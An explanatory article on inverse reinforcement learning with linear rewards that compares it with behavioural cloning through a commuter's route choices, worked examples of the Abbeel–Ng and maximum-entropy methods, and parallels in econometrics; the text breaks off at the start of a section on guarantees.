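# Inverse reinforcement learning with linear rewards: when a few well-chosen features generalise better than imitating behaviour

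## What is the difference between copying a person's actions and learning their goal?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods are machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from their actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a numerical score and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high one. An IRL algorithm starts with the behaviour and searches for the score. The main alternative, behavioural cloning, fits a rule that reproduces the person's actions without inferring what the person wants. Both are forms of imitation learning, which trains systems on human demonstrations. IRL is also related to the older study of revealed preferences in economics and psychology. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that current work on eliciting preferences typically deals with single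 choices, while IRL deals with sequences in which each choice affects the next.

### One commute, in the terms of the field

Suppose a commuter reaches a fork near her home every morning. The motorway gets her to work in 20 minutes for a $4 toll, and the back road takes 35 minutes and costs nothing. A recorder in her car logs two months of trips, and she takes the motorway on every one.

The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, which here means her position, the traffic, the time and her destination. An *action* is something she can do in a state, such as turning onto the motorway. The *dynamics* are how the state changes in response to actions. Traffic is partly random, so the dynamics are usually written as a probability, T(s′ | s, a), that action a in state s leads to state s′. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and the actions a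 person took in them, so each logged trip is one demonstration. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or the probability of each action. As far as the log shows, her policy is to take the motorway at the fork.

None of these terms refers to what she wants. That is the job of the *reward*, a number for each state or action that expresses how much the modeller assumes she wants it. A *feature* is a measured property of a state or action, here the minutes she drives and the dollars she pays. A *linear reward* is a weighted sum of features:

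R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … = w·φ(s, a)

The designer chooses the features φ, and the algorithm learns the weights w. If each minute has a weight of −1 and each dollar a weight of −2, the motorway totals −20 − 8 = −28 and the back road −35, so a driver with those weights takes the motorway. States, actions, dynamics and reward together make up a Markov decision process, which Arora and Doshi (2018) describe in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as by far the most popular framework for modelling the person in IRL.

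### What goes in and what comes out

Behavioural cloning takes pairs of states and actions and returns a policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes it as ordinary supervised learning. The engineer collects demonstrations, chooses a form for the policy (such as a linear function or a neural network) and a loss that measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrated ones, then adjusts the parameters until the loss is small. The procedure doesn't require a map of the roads or a description of the driver's goal.

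IRL requires more input than copying actions does, and its output is different. Arora and Doshi define the inputs as the demonstrations and a Markov decision process with its reward missing, and the output as the reward that best explains the demonstrations, meaning that the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, or nearly so, under that reward. The inputs include the dynamics, which Ramachandran and Amir, who gave IRL a probabilistic form, mention explicitly when they define it as learning the reward "given the dynamics of the system" and the expert's behaviour. Some later methods don't need an explicit model, but they still need a simulator or a physical system in which to try out candidate policies.

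Choosing or predicting actions from a reward also requires a *planner*, an algorithm that computes good actions from the reward and the dynamics. Many IRL methods run the planner during learning to check whether the current weights reproduce the person's behaviour, and any prediction in a new place requires running it again. When the roads change, the IRL model can adapt because we give it the new road map. An ordinary clone does not take a road map as input, so a fair comparison has to account for the IRL model's extra information.

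### Acting for a person and predicting one

People build these models for two purposes. The first is to have a machine do the task in the person's place. Arora and Doshi's best-known example is helicopter flight. Researchers inferred a pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used reinforcement learning on the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The second is to predict what the person will do so that a machine can act around them. Arora and Doshi cite work on forecasting taxi routes and pedestrian movements, and their running example is a self-driving car that has to anticipate the driver already in the lane when it merges into congested traffic.

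Learning a person's goal and copying their actions have different standards of success. A car that drives the commuter to work does well if she would rate the trip as highly as the one she would have made, even if it takes a road she never uses. If the car instead has to predict her turns, it fails when it predicts the wrong road, even if that road would have been a sensible choice. Arora and Doshi describe two measures that correspond to these standards. The first, inverse learning error, is the gap in value between the person's policy and the learned policy, with both valued under the person's true reward. It can be zero even when the policies choose different actions, provided both are optimal. Researchers can compute it only in test problems where they wrote the reward themselves, because nobody has the true reward for a real person. The second measure is the percentage of demonstrated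 state–action pairs that the learned policy matches.

Whether skilled planning helps also depends on the machine's purpose. A planner that finds a better route than the commuter would have found is useful when the machine is driving, but it causes an error when the machine is predicting which route she will take.

### The original case for learning goals

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave the problem an early mathematical treatment, aimed at both acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Ng and Russell argued that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition ...", as Jordan Alexander quotes it in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). This argument has become the field's standard justification for learning rewards.

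A reward can describe behaviour much more succinctly than a policy. A complete policy for a city with 1,000 junctions and 1,000 possible destinations needs a million entries, one for each pair, while the commuter's reward needs two weights. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it leaves out the road map and the planner needed to turn those weights into a policy. The reward is also not always the shorter description. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) bases the choice between cloning and IRL on whether the policy or the reward describes the behaviour more concisely. It favours the reward for a four-legged robot choosing where to put its feet, because a criterion for a stable foothold carries over to new terrain. It favours the policy for many manipulation tasks, because it is hard to say which features of the scene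 matter to the task, while the demonstrated movements are often easy to model.

Robustness and transfer are larger claims, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list the whole statement as a "presupposition" of the method, which seems right. In its favour, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) reported in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm recovered rewards that held up under changed dynamics, well enough to train new policies after significant changes to the environment. They also reported that it greatly outperformed earlier methods in these tests.

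Learning a goal from behaviour is difficult in theory because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell identify this as a key issue in their abstract. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is therefore unclear whether a learned reward will lead to the right behaviour under new dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of how behaviour arises from reward, transfer to different dynamics cannot be guaranteed, even when the old and new dynamics are close. A learned reward may still transfer well in a given case, but this has to be demonstrated rather than assumed.

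### The same argument in economics

Economists had met a version of this problem a generation earlier. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised his colleagues for forecasting the effects of government policy from statistical relationships in past data, which they assumed would survive a change in policy. He argued, in a passage Marcellino and Salmon quote in full, that these relationships consist of people's "optimal decision rules", which vary systematically with the conditions people face, so any change in policy will alter them. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment that economists mistook for a stable trade-off governments could exploit.

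In Estrella and Fuhrer's restatement of Lucas's argument, forward-looking people base their decisions partly on what they expect policymakers to do, so when policymakers visibly change their behaviour, people should change their forecasts and therefore their decisions. A regression on past behaviour corresponds to a clone, and a change of government policy corresponds to a change in the dynamics. The remedy that followed from Lucas's argument was to estimate whatever stays the same when policy changes, such as preferences, and derive the new decision rules from that. IRL does the same by estimating a reward and deriving new behaviour from it when the dynamics change.

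The parallel holds only if people notice the change and work out a new best response. A commuter who has not heard about a new road will go on driving as her clone predicts. The argument also shows only that decision rules change. We must separately assume that preferences stay fixed, which is plausible for the value a commuter places on her time over a few months but less so over a decade. How much decision rules shift is an empirical question. Marcellino and Salmon observe that some economists accept the critique almost without question while many others ignore it, which would be odd if the shifts were always large or always negligible.

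### Where a clone goes wrong

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the contrast carefully: a cloned policy depends on the dynamics of its training data, and a reward can "in principle" transfer to others. The commute shows both halves of that sentence. Take a clone that maps the commuter's position to a turn, which fits two months of logs perfectly. Then take two linear rewards that fit the same logs equally well. One treats a dollar as equivalent to two minutes and the other treats it as equivalent to one. (Any value below 3.75 minutes fits, since she pays $4 to save 15 minutes.)

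| Situation | Motorway | Back road | Clone | Reward, $1 = 2 min | Reward, $1 = 1 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trips | 20 min, $4 | 35 min | Motorway | Motorway | Motorway |
| She drives to the airport instead | 30 min, $4 | 25 min | Motorway | Back road | Back road |
| A bypass shortens the back road | 20 min, $4 | 25 min | Motorway | Back road | Motorway |
| Other drivers crowd onto the motorway | 30 min, $4 | 35 min | Motorway | Back road | Motorway |

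The clone gives the same answer in every row. It fails on her trip to the airport because the destination never varied in the logs, so no algorithm could have learned from them that destinations matter. If she does value a dollar at two minutes, it also fails once there is a bypass, because the rule "take the motorway" reflects the old travel times but contains no separate estimate of them to update. Crowding causes the same problem, except that the change comes from other people, whose behaviour is part of the dynamics for a single driver and can shift even when the roads stay the same. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that even a slight change in the environment will probably make a learned policy unusable. That is too strong as a general rule, since many changes leave the best action the same, but it describes these cases. A clone that drives the car itself can also accumulate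 errors, even when nothing in the environment changes.

The last column shows how the learned reward can fail. If the commuter's true rate is two minutes per dollar and the algorithm settles on one minute per dollar, the learned goal does no better than the clone in the last two rows. Both rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly, so two months of identical trips can't show which is correct.

A better clone would also be easy to build. Its inputs could be the minutes and tolls of each available route, and the logs could include mornings when those varied and she sometimes chose differently. Supervised learning would then find a rule such as "take the motorway when it saves at least two minutes per dollar", which would get every row right without any notion of a goal. For a single choice between two roads, IRL would arrive at the same rule. Osa and colleagues note a more general result from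 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon in 2016. Under a maximum-entropy assumption, recovering a reward is the mathematical dual of matching how often the expert visits each state and takes each action, which implies that cloning and IRL can be equivalent under certain conditions.

The better clone borrowed the features and also the route planning needed to compute them. The number of minutes to the airport by the back road has to be computed by planning a route through the road network, because a camera at the fork can't measure it. So when a model with a learned linear reward predicts people better than a clone does, the learned goal is only one possible reason. The designer may have supplied features that would have helped any method equally, or the planner may have used information about the new situation that the clone never received. An engineer with a fixed budget needs to know which of the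 three explains the advantage in order to choose between spending the money on inferring rewards, on better features for an ordinary clone, or on an accurate model of the roads.

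## How are the weights of a linear reward learned from demonstrations?

Once a designer has picked minutes and tolls as the features, the next step is to learn how much weight the person gives each one. The standard methods add up the minutes and dollars in the recorded trips, calculate the totals that a candidate set of weights would lead to, and adjust the weights until the totals match.

### A policy's value depends only on its feature totals

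Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the reasoning behind this for a reward on states, R(s) = w·φ(s). Features of actions work in the same way. They use a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. The value of a policy π is the discounted total reward it collects on average:

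V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum. The remaining factor, μ(π), is the policy's *feature expectations*. It gives the average total of each feature that the policy collects, discounted over time if a discount is used.

If two policies have the same feature expectations, they have the same value under every w. So if a machine spends as many minutes and dollars as the driver, it does as well as she does by her own standards, even if nobody knows them. Abbeel and Ng use this to derive a performance guarantee and a bound on how many demonstrations it requires.

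One example is a driver who makes two regular trips and, unlike the commuter at the fork, doesn't always choose the same road.

| Trip | Free road | Toll road | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | A: 20 min | B: 10 min, $2 | B on 73.1% of trips |
| Choice 2 | C: 30 min | D: 25 min, $4 | C on 73.1% of trips |

On choice 1 she averages 0.269 × 20 + 0.731 × 10 = 12.69 minutes and 0.731 × $2 = $1.46. Over one trip of each kind she averages about 41.3 minutes and $2.54. (Trips this short need no discount.)

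### Guess the weights, plan, compare, repeat

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a policy, or a mixture of policies, whose feature expectations match the person's. It runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the person's behaviour beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The length of w cannot exceed 1, since otherwise larger weights would inflate the margin.
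3. If the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add its feature expectations to the list, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same optimisation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two groups of points. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that doesn't need a support vector machine solver. It keeps a running blend of the feature expectations found so far and sets the weights to the person's totals minus this blend. After each planning step, it moves the blend along the line towards the new policy's feature expectations, stopping at the point closest to the person's totals.

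Here is the simpler version applied to the driver, starting from a policy that always takes the free roads A and C. (The published method scales features to lie between 0 and 1, which this illustration skips.)

| Round | Weight per minute | Weight per dollar | Distance from her totals | Best roads under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.66 | +2.54 | 9.02 | B and D |
| 2 | −0.32 | −0.80 | 0.86 | B and C |
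| 3 | +0.26 | −0.33 | 0.42 | A and C |

The starting policy takes 50 minutes and uses no toll roads. The driver's real trips are quicker and cost more, so the round 1 weights reward both speed and paying tolls. The planner then takes both toll roads, which overshoots her real behaviour. The round 2 weights make a dollar equivalent to 2.5 minutes, a plausible trade-off, but the round 3 weights imply that she enjoys long drives. The distance to her feature expectations keeps shrinking even though the weights change erratically. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may not recover the true reward, and their guarantee depends only on matching the feature expectations.

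The output is a list of policies. A designer can inspect them and choose one, or the machine can pick one at random before each run, with probabilities set so that its average totals match the demonstrator's. To match this driver exactly, the machine takes A and C on 26.9% of days, B and D on 26.9%, and B and C on the other 46.2%.

### Gridworlds and driving styles

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had one feature, equal to 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. About one region in ten carried a reward, and the algorithm was not given their locations. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of attempts produced a random move instead. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy, and the algorithm had the exact dynamics and an exact planner.

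They compared IRL with three simple ways of copying the expert. One repeated the expert's action in any cell visited in the demonstrations and acted at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, either drawing actions at the expert's frequencies there or always taking the expert's most common action. Averaged over 20 grids, IRL came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrated runs, far fewer than the copying methods needed. The region-based policies never reached the expert's level, even with 100,000 runs. IRL needed even fewer runs when the algorithm was given the regions that carried rewards in advance.

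The setup of the comparison favoured IRL, because the algorithm had only 64 weights to learn for 16,384 cells and its features were exactly the ones that Abbeel and Ng had used to build the reward. The region-based policies had the same 64 features but couldn't make good use of them, because the right move inside a region depends on where the rewards are relative to the agent. In IRL, the planner works this out. Abbeel and Ng did not test a cloned policy whose inputs included the direction and distance to each rewarded region, which would have been a closer competitor. The experiment is good evidence that suitable features and a planner together reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

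Abbeel and Ng's other experiment was a simulated motorway on which the car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Of the 15 features, five described the car's position across the road and ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, which gave 1,200 samples per style. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and Abbeel and Ng then chose a policy by inspection.

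| Style | Collision feature, demonstrated | Collision feature, learned | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | +0.009 |

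The learned policies reproduced each style, and the weights on collisions had the expected signs, with a value near zero for the driver who ignored other cars. The match was looser elsewhere. For example, the driver who tried to hit cars spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, against 32% for the policy learned from that driver. The experiment included no cloned policy for comparison, and because nobody had specified a true reward, Abbeel and Ng could judge success only by comparing feature totals and watching the car.

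### From a mixture of policies to one set of weights

A mixture of policies is an awkward model of a person. It explains the driver's inconsistency by supposing that she follows different plans on different days, always taking A under some plans and always taking B under others. The mixture also isn't unique, since others that include the plan "A and D" match her totals just as well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raised this objection and proposed a model in which one set of weights produces varied behaviour.

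Their model uses *noisy rationality*, the assumption that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. For a path ζ with feature totals f(ζ), and dynamics without randomness, this gives

P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible paths and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely. When there are two options, a reward advantage of 1 means that a person takes the better one 73.1% of the time, and an advantage of 3 raises this to 95.3%. Better options are more likely, but no option is impossible, so one odd trip in the log can't rule out every set of weights.

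*Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) uses a version for single actions, in which a parameter β multiplies the value of each action. It cites Luce's 1959 work for the use of this version as a model of human decisions. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best action. In a linear model, doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling all the weights, so researchers commonly fix β at 1. The size of the learned weights then reflects both how much she cares about the features and how consistent she is.

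The probability of a route depends on whether the formula applies to whole paths or to one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Their path model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that compares actions by the value of the best route following each would give the two roads at the first junction equal probability, so the separate route would get 50% and the other two 25% each. This second model's probabilities change on the return journey, because the driver meets the junctions on the same roads in a different order.

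The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends choosing the least committed distribution that fits the known facts. Entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), measures how spread out a distribution is. Here the known facts are the person's average feature totals, f̃. So the problem is to maximise entropy subject to Σ P(ζ)f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Attaching a multiplier to each constraint and setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

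log P(ζ) = w·f(ζ) + constant

which is the exponential formula again. The multipliers on the feature constraints are the reward weights.

To find their values, we maximise the probability of the recorded trips. The average log-probability of a trip is w·f̃ − log Z(w), and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ)f(ζ)

or observed feature totals minus predicted ones. If the person pays more in tolls than the model predicts, the weight on tolls goes up. At the best weights the two totals are equal, so this method matches feature expectations just as Abbeel and Ng's does. With deterministic dynamics the problem is also convex, so small steps along the gradient can't get stuck at a false optimum.

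### Fitting the driver's weights

With both weights at zero, the model predicts a 50–50 split on each choice.

| | Observed | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, minutes | 12.69 | 15.00 | −2.31 |
| Choice 1, tolls | $1.46 | $1.00 | +0.46 |
| Choice 2, minutes | 28.66 | 27.50 | +1.16 |
| Choice 2, tolls | $1.08 | $2.00 | −0.92 |

The summed gradient is about −1.16 for minutes and −0.46 for tolls, so both weights should become negative. A step of 0.05 times the gradient moves them to about −0.058 per minute and −0.023 per dollar. The model now predicts B on 63% of trips, closer to the truth, but C on only 45%, further from it. The next gradient is therefore positive for minutes (+0.39) and strongly negative for tolls (−0.92), so the next step makes the minutes weight less negative and the toll weight more negative. With steps of this size, the weights take dozens of rounds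 to settle. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature, reaches −0.185 per minute and −0.462 per dollar in one step.

For this small problem we can also find the answer by hand. Let a be the cost of a minute and b the cost of a dollar, so that the weights are −a and −b. Under noisy rationality, the logarithm of the odds between two options equals the difference in their rewards, and odds of 73.1 to 26.9 have a logarithm of 1. Choosing B over A saves 10 minutes and costs $2. Choosing C over D costs 5 minutes and saves $4. So

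10a − 2b = 1
−5a + 4b = 1

Doubling the first equation and adding the second gives 15a = 3, so a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. The weights are −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per dollar, so the driver will spend a dollar to save 2.5 minutes, or $24 to save an hour. Choice 1 alone would have given one equation with two unknowns, which many sets of weights satisfy. These weights would probably not have fitted a third kind of trip exactly, and following the gradient would then have led to the best compromise.

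### The same model in economics

Economists call this one-shot case the conditional logit and have used it since Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s. It is also a logistic regression on the differences in minutes and tolls between the roads, so a behavioural clone given those differences as inputs would learn the same two weights.

The correspondence extends to sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how econometricians and machine-learning researchers independently arrived at similar models. The economists' version assumes that people always take the best option but know things the researcher doesn't, such as that they are late that morning. If these influences follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the choices look exponentially noisy to the researcher. The machine-learning version gives the person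 a bonus for varying her actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two versions produce identical behaviour when the noise and the bonus have matching scales, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them. The difference could still matter for a car that drives for her. If she took the toll road because she was late, the car should take it on other mornings when she is late, but not if she took it because she chose badly.

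### Allowing for luck

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled random dynamics by multiplying each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the random events along it. They described this as an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

The approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose the driver, with her weight of −0.2 per minute, can take a main road for 15 minutes or a shortcut across a railway. The shortcut takes 5 minutes if the barrier is up and 45 if it is down. Each happens half the time, and she can't tell which in advance. The main road has a reward of −3, and the shortcut has −1 if the barrier is up and −9 if it is down. The 2008 formula gives these outcomes relative weights of exp(−3) = 0.050, ½exp(−1) = 0.184 and ½exp(−9) = 0.00006. It therefore predicts that she takes the shortcut 79% of the time, although the shortcut averages 25 minutes,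 and that she almost always finds the barrier up when she does. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the formula treats good luck as something a person can obtain by accepting a small reduction in reward, equal to the negative logarithm of its probability.

Later work by Ziebart and others corrected this by using *causal entropy*. It adds up the uncertainty in each action given the state at that moment, and leaves out the uncertainty in how the world responds. Maximising causal entropy, with the same requirement to match feature totals, leads to three equations:

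Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the reward for an action now plus the expected value of the state it leads to. V is a "soft" maximum of Q over the available actions, which is close to the best Q when one action is much better than the rest. The last equation is noisy rationality applied to Q. Because Q averages over random outcomes before the exponential is applied, the shortcut is worth −5 against −3 for the main road, and the predicted share of trips by the shortcut falls to 12%. The gradient is still observed totals minus predicted totals. When nothing is random, the causal and original versions agree.

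Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used another approach to derive the original formula rigorously for random dynamics. They also found that the published algorithms only approximated the formula's predicted totals, which the original authors confirmed, and that an exact algorithm learned better rewards in their experiments. Exact computation doesn't change the formula, so it would still send the driver over the railway on 79% of her trips.

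### What planning inside the loop costs

The driver's two choices need no planner because each involves only two known options. In a city, the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so it is impossible to compute the predicted totals by listing them all. Ziebart and colleagues instead use two passes over the road network. A backward pass from the destination adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to get there from each junction, which gives the probability of each turn. A forward pass from the start then uses these probabilities to calculate how often the driver is expected to use each road. On a map of Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them, the fitted model predicted taxi routes better than the IRL methods they compared it with. They still considered only a limited set of reasonably good paths, partly to save time.

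Learning the weights takes a lot of computation because a typical algorithm has to find the optimal policy again each time the weights change, as Cooke, Klyne and Zhang (2023) point out in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*. Rawat and Rust put one sweep of planning at the order of |A||S|² operations, for |A| actions and |S| states, and planning takes many sweeps. With three actions and 300,000 states, one sweep would take about 270 billion operations. A road network needs far fewer, since each turn leads to just one road and a sweep only has to visit the 900,000 transitions. Problems with several continuous quantities don't get this reduction, and four quantities divided into 100 levels each make 100 million states.

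*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) reports timings for a small simulated car-on-a-hill problem with 10,000 states. Methods that planned again at every weight update, on the order of 1,000 times, took 114.86 seconds to run the loop that fits the weights. Methods that moved the planning outside that loop took 1.84 seconds to run it, plus the time for about ten rounds of planning.

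One way to avoid repeated planning is to clone the demonstrated behaviour first. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) adapts an econometric technique that estimates how often people take each action in each state, then uses those frequencies to calculate the long-run consequences of each action. This takes one large matrix calculation instead of a new plan for each set of weights. The method needs enough data to estimate the frequencies well, so it is least useful when demonstrations are scarce.

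Zeng and Garcia (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, instead update the policy and the reward together in a single loop. They warn that some faster methods save time by estimating the reward less accurately, so it can no longer be used to predict behaviour under new dynamics. With enough engineering, the computation is manageable even at a very large scale. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million trips, which improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. That model has far more parameters than a reward with a few weights chosen by hand, but its developers still had to solve the same problem of planning routes while learning what travellers want from them.

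## Why can a few weights predict behaviour in states nobody demonstrated?

The driver's weights, −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per dollar, came from her choices between four roads. These two numbers alone aren't enough to predict what she will do on roads she has never driven. The features have to measure new roads in the same units as the old ones. A planner has to work out the minutes and tolls that each action leads to on the new map. The modeller also has to assume that she will keep pursuing the same reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) presents IRL in terms of this last assumption, that the expert has a reward that would produce the desired behaviour if someone planned with it in the new environment.

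### Three routes in a new town

Suppose the driver moves to a town with three routes to her new office. We can calculate each route's reward by multiplying its minutes and tolls by her weights and adding the results. The noisy rationality model then converts these rewards into the share of trips we expect her to make on each route.

| Route | Minutes | Toll | Reward | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
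| E | 40 | $1 | −8 − 0.5 = −8.5 | 25% |
| F | 30 | $3 | −6 − 1.5 = −7.5 | 69% |
| G | 50 | none | −10 | 6% |

The model can predict her choices between new roads because the trades they involve repeat or combine trades she has already faced. F saves ten minutes over E and costs $2 more, which is the same trade she faced between roads A and B, so the model predicts the same odds of 73.1 to 26.9. She has never faced the trade between E and G, which is ten minutes for $1, but it combines two trades she has faced. Taking B instead of A saves ten minutes for $2, and taking C instead of D loses five minutes and saves $4. Seven-sixths of the first trade plus a third of the second comes to ten minutes saved for $1. Under a linear reward, the log-odds combine in the same proportions. The log-odds were 1 for each of the old trades, so for E against G they are 7/6 + 1/3 = 1.5.

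With two features, any two trades that aren't multiples of each other can be combined to make every other trade. With k features, k independent trades are needed, and if the demonstrations contain fewer, some combinations of weights stay undetermined. The weights can predict behaviour in a new state as long as the trades there are combinations of demonstrated ones.

Other learners do equally well or worse in the new town, depending on what information they receive about the roads. If a clone's only input is the junction where she is, it records how often she turned onto B at one junction and onto C at another, and it has no entry for a junction in a different town.

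IRL with *indicator features* does no better. Each road has its own feature, equal to 1 on that road and 0 elsewhere. The model fits the recorded trips perfectly by giving B a weight 1 higher than A and C a weight 1 higher than D. The trips don't affect the weights for E, F and G, so these stay at their starting value, usually zero, and the model predicts a third of her trips on each. This learner has inferred a reward and would plan with it correctly, but it can't make useful predictions about the new town.

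If a clone takes the minutes and toll of each route as input and scores every route with the same rule, it is the same logit model as before, with the same two weights, and it predicts 25%, 69% and 6%. The clone must score each route separately, because a classifier with four inputs, for the minutes and tolls of a left road and a right road, has no inputs for a third route.

The clone and the IRL model also make the same mistakes. If the town opened a fourth route that differed from F by only one block, both would predict that the driver takes one of these two routes 82% of the time, up from 69% for F alone, even though the driver would hardly notice the difference between them. For one-shot choices like these, both models generalise because of their features, and describing the weights as a goal doesn't improve the prediction.

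### What the planner adds

Planning matters when the consequences of a choice come several steps later. Suppose that elsewhere in the new town the driver comes to a fork. The left road takes 5 minutes and ends at a river, where she can pay $8 to cross a bridge in 5 minutes or take a free detour of 40 minutes. The right road takes 15 minutes and leads to another free road, which takes 10 minutes.

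A clone whose features describe only the next road compares 5 minutes on the left with 15 on the right and predicts that she turns left on 88% of trips. A planner adds up the rewards along each route. The totals are −6 for the left road and the bridge, −9 for the left road and the detour, and −5 for the two roads on the right, so the planner predicts that she turns right on 72% of trips. If the bridge closes, the planner's figure rises to 98%, while the clone still predicts a left turn on 88%.

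The clone could catch up again if its features were the total minutes and tolls of whole routes, but computing those totals takes a planner, as it did at the commuter's fork. Chance makes this harder. If the driver learns whether a railway barrier is down only when she reaches it, she chooses among plans for what to do in each case. A plan's average minutes depend on the dynamics and on her later choices, so an engineer who wants to use these averages as inputs to a clone needs a model of the roads and a way to plan with it.

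The planner's advantage also depends on the driver pursuing the reward and looking ahead to do so. If she doesn't know about the bridge toll, the clone that takes only the next road as input will probably predict her choices better.

### One weight for every state

On a familiar map, a planner can still use indicator features to predict behaviour in places where nobody recorded any. Suppose the demonstrations show people walking to a railway station from the north side of town. If the fitted reward has a large weight on the station and small equal penalties for every street, the planner can predict routes from the south side too. However, higher weights on the streets along the recorded walks can explain those walks equally well, and the planner would then predict that a walker from the south goes out of her way to use those streets.

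In the extreme case, a learned reward can be a clone in disguise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that cloning with a given set of policies is equivalent to IRL with a particular set of rewards, namely the logarithms of those policies' action probabilities. The equations for planning with causal entropy show what such a reward does. Set the reward to log π(a | s). If every later state has value 0, then Q(s, a) = log π(a | s), and the value of the current state is

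V(s) = log Σₐ exp(log π(a | s)) = log Σₐ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0

Every state therefore has the same value, so looking ahead makes no difference and the planner returns π, the policy the clone would have used. The dynamics don't affect this result, so it holds on any map.

At the driver's old fork, this reward is log 0.731 = −0.31 for road B and log 0.269 = −1.31 for road A. If roadworks double the time on B, the planner still predicts B on 73.1% of trips. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for each state–action pair, a linear reward can represent any reward, including this one. Restricting the reward to one weight on minutes and one on tolls makes it respond to the roadworks, because it can't keep B equally attractive when B's travel time doubles.

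A test by Villin and colleagues shows that a reward on indicator features may transfer poorly to new environments. They generated random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 expert trajectories, and measured the worst loss of value over 1,000 sets of dynamics that the methods had not seen. When all the demonstrations came from a single environment, the loss was 0.18 for IRL and 0.15 for behavioural cloning. On a second collection of problems, the losses were 0.24 and 0.20. IRL had more information, since it planned afresh for each new environment while the clone used one fixed policy, yet it did slightly worse. It did better than the clone only when its demonstrations came from several different environments.

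### What matching feature totals guarantees

Sharing features across states also limits how many demonstrations a learner needs. Abbeel and Ng prove this in two steps for a learner that acts in the same environment as the person demonstrating.

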